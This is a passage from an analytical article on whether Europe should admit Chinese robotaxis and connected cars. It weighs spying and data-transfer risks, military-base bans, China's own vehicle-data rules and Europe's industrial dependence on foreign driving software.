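In France, companies want to run the cars in dense, profitable city centres, but Laurence Debrincat of the Paris region's transport authority wants them in suburbs and rural areas with little public transport. Thomas Matagne, who founded a French ridesharing company, asks whether governments should pay for this.

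Public funding could make a supplier's nationality more important. If a transport authority paid for robotaxis in the suburbs, the service could fall under a public contract, and the EU is considering excluding high-risk suppliers from at least some such contracts.

### Fourteen lawmakers ask about BYD

On 4 November 2026, 14 of the European Parliament's 720 members sent the European Commission written questions about the Chinese carmaker BYD. They wanted the EU's cybersecurity agency to assess the threat BYD's cars pose and possibly add the company to a list of high-risk suppliers, according to AsiaOne's *EU lawmakers push for bloc to assess security threat from BYD cars* (2026). They also asked whether the Commission would exclude BYD from public purchasing and restrict Chinese vehicles' access to infrastructure with both civilian and military uses.

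The month before, the US military had banned BYD cars from Kadena Air Base, on the Japanese island of Okinawa, calling the risk "unacceptable" and "unmitigable" without giving details. François Kalfon, the French member who led the initiative, cited China's 2017 intelligence law and measures by Poland, Britain and Israel. He also said Norwegian soldiers had found that Chinese vehicles rented for an exercise had filmed them and their access codes to military bases.

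If the Norwegian story is accurate, it is one of the most concrete incidents in the debate. But Kalfon did not name the make of car, and AsiaOne did not report that the recordings left the vehicles. Many modern cars, including European ones, have cameras that could film a soldier typing a code. The incident would be a serious security lapse, but it would be evidence of Chinese spying only if someone in China obtained the recordings or tried to.

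The Kadena ban is also hard to interpret. A military may have secret evidence for such a decision, or it may simply prefer not to take a risk it can easily avoid.

BYD replied that nobody in China can remotely access data stored or processed in its cars or in the cloud. It said BYD Europe does not make such data available to other BYD companies or third parties in China. An independent auditor could test much of this by examining servers and access records.

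The reply covers data but not software updates, which could change what a car records and where it sends the recordings.

Pony.ai would find the same promise harder to keep. A carmaker can sell a finished car and never see what its cameras recorded, but a robotaxi developer has to investigate mistakes. Pony.ai could have a team in Croatia do this work, but that would cost more than using its existing engineers in China.

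The Commission usually answers written questions within six weeks, in this case by about 16 December. Its answer would not impose a ban, because written questions create no new powers and the Cybersecurity Act 2 was still under negotiation.

In September the Commission had proposed rules for public tenders that could increase the European content of winning bids. These would not necessarily exclude BYD, which has a factory in Hungary. Restricting companies by where they build their cars would therefore have different results from restricting them by who could force them to misuse those cars.

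Excluding BYD from public purchasing would not affect Verne, which bought its own cars from another manufacturer. A broader exclusion of Chinese driving systems could affect Leuven, Belgium, sooner than Zagreb. Newmobility.news reports that WeRide runs an automated bus on a fixed loop in Leuven with De Lijn, the regional public transport operator.

Kalfon also wrote to the French prime minister, Sébastien Lecornu, asking for national measures against spying through Chinese connected cars. Such measures may bring quicker results, since a government can decide who enters its military bases without waiting for an EU law.

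### Restrictions near military sites

Several governments have acted or prepared to act without public proof that a Chinese car has spied on a military base. Most of the examples in this table come from *Smartphones on wheels*, published in early 2026 by the Centre for Eastern Studies (OSW), a research institute in Warsaw.

| Country | Measure | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | Some defence institutions tightened rules on electric vehicles near selected sites | By early 2026 |
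| Poland | The defence ministry was preparing to limit the entry of Chinese-made vehicles to protected military areas | In preparation in early 2026 |
| Israel | The military reportedly barred Chinese cars from bases and withdrew those used by senior officers | By early 2026 |
| United States | The military banned BYD cars from Kadena Air Base in Japan | October 2026 |

Poland had probably moved beyond preparation by November, since Kalfon referred to measures it had taken, though he did not specify them. OSW describes the British rules as covering electric vehicles, not only Chinese ones. British media reported that the defence ministry had warned staff not to hold sensitive conversations in cars.

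Civilian agencies have issued warnings too. The Czech cybersecurity agency rated data transfers to China and the remote administration of equipment from China as high-risk threats, citing connected cars as an example. Estonia's foreign intelligence service warned in 2024 that Chinese electric cars in Europe could send data to China.

These measures show concern about Chinese cars, but they are not evidence of what the cars have done. A base loses very little by turning the cars away, so its commander can reasonably act on a suspicion that would not justify banning them nationwide.

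Banning cars from entering a military base does not affect cars on the road outside. Robotaxis may pass a base more often than private cars do, but their software can keep them off a particular road every time, without signs or police.

### What China demands of foreign cars

OSW believes Europe could learn from China, which has treated foreign connected cars as a security risk for years. Some of its restrictions were informal and varied from place to place. In August 2023, a notice at the airport car park in Yueyang, in southern China, read "Confidential controlled area. Teslas may not enter". Staff explained that the cars can film their surroundings after the owner leaves, and the ban applied even to employees' Teslas. The airport in Changsha, in the same province, had no such rule.

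Tesla had opened a data centre in Shanghai in 2021 to store its Chinese data locally, but the restrictions continued. In April 2024, the Model 3 and Model Y passed a Chinese data-security test, which Tesla said would give its cars access to more places. The test is officially voluntary and open to Chinese and foreign manufacturers.

The test covers what a car collects and what it sends out. Before pictures leave the car, its software must detect at least 90% of faces and number plates and make them unrecognisable. The car must not collect personal data from the cabin unless the driver allows it. Since August 2025 the test has also checked whether cameras and other sensors collect more detail than their function needs.

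OSW wants the EU to require an additional security certificate from all carmakers. It suggests that a smaller group of EU countries go ahead with common standards if all of them can't agree. It also argues that governments could defend stricter rules to Chinese officials by pointing to China's own rules.

This argument works best as a reply to China's commerce ministry, which told the Commission in April that "non-technical risk" was subjective and arbitrary. China's own standards body has written that foreign-brand cars bring "potential and incalculable security risks", which a laboratory could hardly measure. China's rules make it difficult for the Chinese government to object to the principle behind the EU's approach, though they do not prove that the approach is fair.

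Copying the Chinese test would protect privacy more than security. BYD, Nio and several other Chinese carmakers have already passed it with some of their models, so a European version would probably not exclude many of them. An update could also change a car's behaviour after it passes. Europe would need to keep checking cars, and OSW warns that many governments lack the means to do so regularly.

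One Chinese proposal would also work badly for robotaxis. Chinese standards experts have suggested a button that stops a car from collecting data about its surroundings near sensitive sites. It would switch off the cameras, lidar and radar, and a light or other sign on the outside would show this. A human could still drive the car, but a robotaxi needs those sensors to drive. A more practical rule would let robotaxis use their sensors near these sites but require them to delete the recordings immediately, or would ban them from the roads concerned.

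China's mapping rules treat certain 3D models, images and navigation maps as state secrets if they are accurate to within ten metres and cover a continuous area of more than 25 square kilometres. Verne's paid service zone covers about 90 square kilometres, and a robotaxi needs a map accurate to much less than ten metres. A full 3D map of the zone would probably be a state secret under China's rules, though a company could argue that its cars record only the streets. The Croatian bill, by contrast, does not require Verne to keep its driving data in Croatia.

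### Whether Europe's data rules favour Chinese companies

OSW is mainly concerned with security. In *Europe's vehicle-data gap*, Wendy Chang of MERICS, a German research institute that studies China, argues that weak European data rules give Chinese carmakers a competitive advantage.

Her main example is again Tesla, which can't take its Chinese road data abroad and has to use Baidu's maps in China. The American government also prevents Tesla from training its AI in China. As a result, Tesla's driver assistance in China has less data to learn from and is less attractive than that of its Chinese rivals.

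Foreign companies in China must keep their data there, but Chinese carmakers face no equivalent barrier in Europe. The GDPR does not always cover information about traffic flows or the electricity grid, or combined technical measurements. Chinese companies can therefore send home much of what they learn from European roads.

The difference in treatment is real, but the Tesla example exaggerates its effect on European companies. One of Tesla's two problems comes from Washington, and Chang gives no reason to think a German carmaker would share it. Mercedes and BMW can also buy driver assistance for their Chinese cars from Momenta, which has plenty of Chinese data. This makes them more dependent on a Chinese supplier, but their customers in China don't have to accept a worse product.

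European law also regulates non-personal data more than the argument suggests. The EU's Data Act covers data from connected products, including cars. OSW notes that Article 32 of the act prohibits giving foreign authorities access to such data where this would conflict with EU or national law. Enforcement is difficult because regulators may never discover a transfer.

The competition argument applies more strongly to robotaxis than to ordinary cars. Buyers choose a car for its price, comfort and range as well as its software, but Pony.ai's whole product is the driving system. The company may be able to use what it learns in Zagreb in Guangzhou or Manchester, as long as it complies with the GDPR. A European developer that tested in Guangzhou would need official permission to bring many of its recordings back to Europe.

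The data advantage from Zagreb is still tiny. The service's 200,000 kilometres are about 0.2% of the more than 100 million that Pony.ai had driven worldwide by September. They are more useful than you would expect from this share because they include Croatian signs, junctions and driving habits, but a European competitor could collect as much data with a few cars.

### How much the intelligence law proves

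Kalfon wrote that Article 7 of China's National Intelligence Law requires companies to cooperate with the state. OSW, relying on the same article, wrote more cautiously that Chinese carmakers "could, in principle, be compelled" to help.

Creemers and Lee, writing for the Dutch government's China Knowledge Network, give more weight to political consequences than to the text of the law, because Chinese companies could lose their European customers if spying were proven.

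Their argument is strongest in peacetime. OSW is particularly worried about a crisis or war, when the Chinese government might no longer care how many cars BYD sold in Europe. The two positions are compatible, because fear of losing sales may prevent routine spying but not sabotage during a conflict, such as one over Taiwan.

This matters for robotaxis because nobody is at the wheel to take over if a malicious update disables the software. For now, however, private cars are a much larger target. Verne had about ten vehicles, while Chinese carmakers, OSW reports, sold about 810,000 in Europe in 2025, almost twice as many as the year before.

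The Zagreb fleet's small size is therefore a good reason not to take urgent measures, but not a strong reason to delay setting rules. Authorities can agree on safeguards much more easily with one operator running ten cars than with several that have already spent millions on their fleets.

### The case for letting the cars in

The strongest point for the Chinese companies is still that nobody has publicly demonstrated systematic spying through their cars. OSW gives two examples, but neither shows that a carmaker used its cars to spy for China. One is the Norwegian test of a Nio, in which the car's requests were mostly checks for map updates. The other is a suspected Chinese tracking device in a British government vehicle, which British news outlets reported in 2023.

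OSW also acknowledges that connected cars from any country are open to attack, and wants stricter standards for every manufacturer. These would also protect against criminals, which a ban on Chinese companies would not. But general standards do less to stop a supplier from misusing its own access, so who the supplier is may still matter.

Waiting for a developer based in the EU might also have left Verne's passengers, city officials and insurers with no experience of robotaxis for years. Private robotaxi fleets in China and the United States more than doubled in 2025, to 8,000 vehicles, according to International Energy Agency figures cited by AFP.

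Some of the resulting know-how stays in Croatia. Verne is gaining experience in running a service, though not in building a driving system. It is learning how to maintain the cars, respond when they need help and satisfy regulators, and it could use that knowledge with another company's software. In May it was already discussing permits with 11 cities in the EU, Britain and the Middle East and considering more than 30 others, according to newmobility.news.

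### Dependence on foreign driving software

Dependence would still be an industrial problem even if every supplier were completely trustworthy. OSW fears that Europe could become a sales market or "an assembly line" for products designed and controlled elsewhere. On this view, the best-paid work and the ability to improve the technology could end up outside Europe.

The newmobility.news article makes a similar point about robotaxis, saying that nearly every service launching in Europe uses Chinese driving software, with Wayve and MOIA as exceptions. This is true of the Zagreb service, which uses Pony.ai's software, but the claim was too broad even with those exceptions because Waymo was already testing in London.

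Boston Consulting Group expects Europe to have about 120,000 robotaxis by 2030, according to newmobility.news, or apparently by 2035, according to AFP. If each carried as many passengers as a Pony.ai car in Guangzhou at four times the fare, it would take in about $62,800 a year, and fares would total roughly $7.5 billion a year. At an assumed fee of 15%, the software suppliers would receive about $1.1 billion of that.

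If Europe also imported all the cars, at $33,000 each over five years, it would pay about $800 million more a year. About a quarter of the fares would then go to suppliers of software and cars. The rest would pay for staff, electricity, insurance, profit and a booking platform that might well be American. The cars would probably cost more than $33,000, so the suppliers' share could be higher.

These sums are small for an economy the size of Europe's. The loss of skills could matter more, because engineers who develop driving systems for taxis can also apply them to lorries, buses and private cars. If European companies buy all their systems, they may find it harder to develop a competitor later or even to judge whether a supplier's update is safe.

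OSW suggests that stricter rules could also serve as industrial policy, for example by requiring carmakers to use European computing services. Such a requirement would create work in Europe and make it easier to inspect what happens to the data. It would not by itself give Europe its own self-driving system, because Pony.ai could use a German data centre and still develop the software in China.

Rules about European content have the same weakness if they depend only on where the car is assembled. The Stellantis van for Luxembourg could satisfy such a rule if Stellantis built it in Europe, even though its driving software came from Pony.ai.

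Excluding Chinese suppliers would not by itself end Europe's reliance on foreign technology, since American and Israeli companies could take their place. Exclusion might be enough for a government worried only about China, but one that wants European technology would also have to support European developers, for instance with test areas and public contracts. It would also have to accept that their first services might be worse or more expensive.

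Operators such as Verne could help those developers if they stayed free to change suppliers. A new developer could enter the market more easily through a company that already had permits, depots and customers in several cities than by building all this itself. But if Verne expands to its next cities with only Pony.ai's system, each new fleet will make switching later more expensive.
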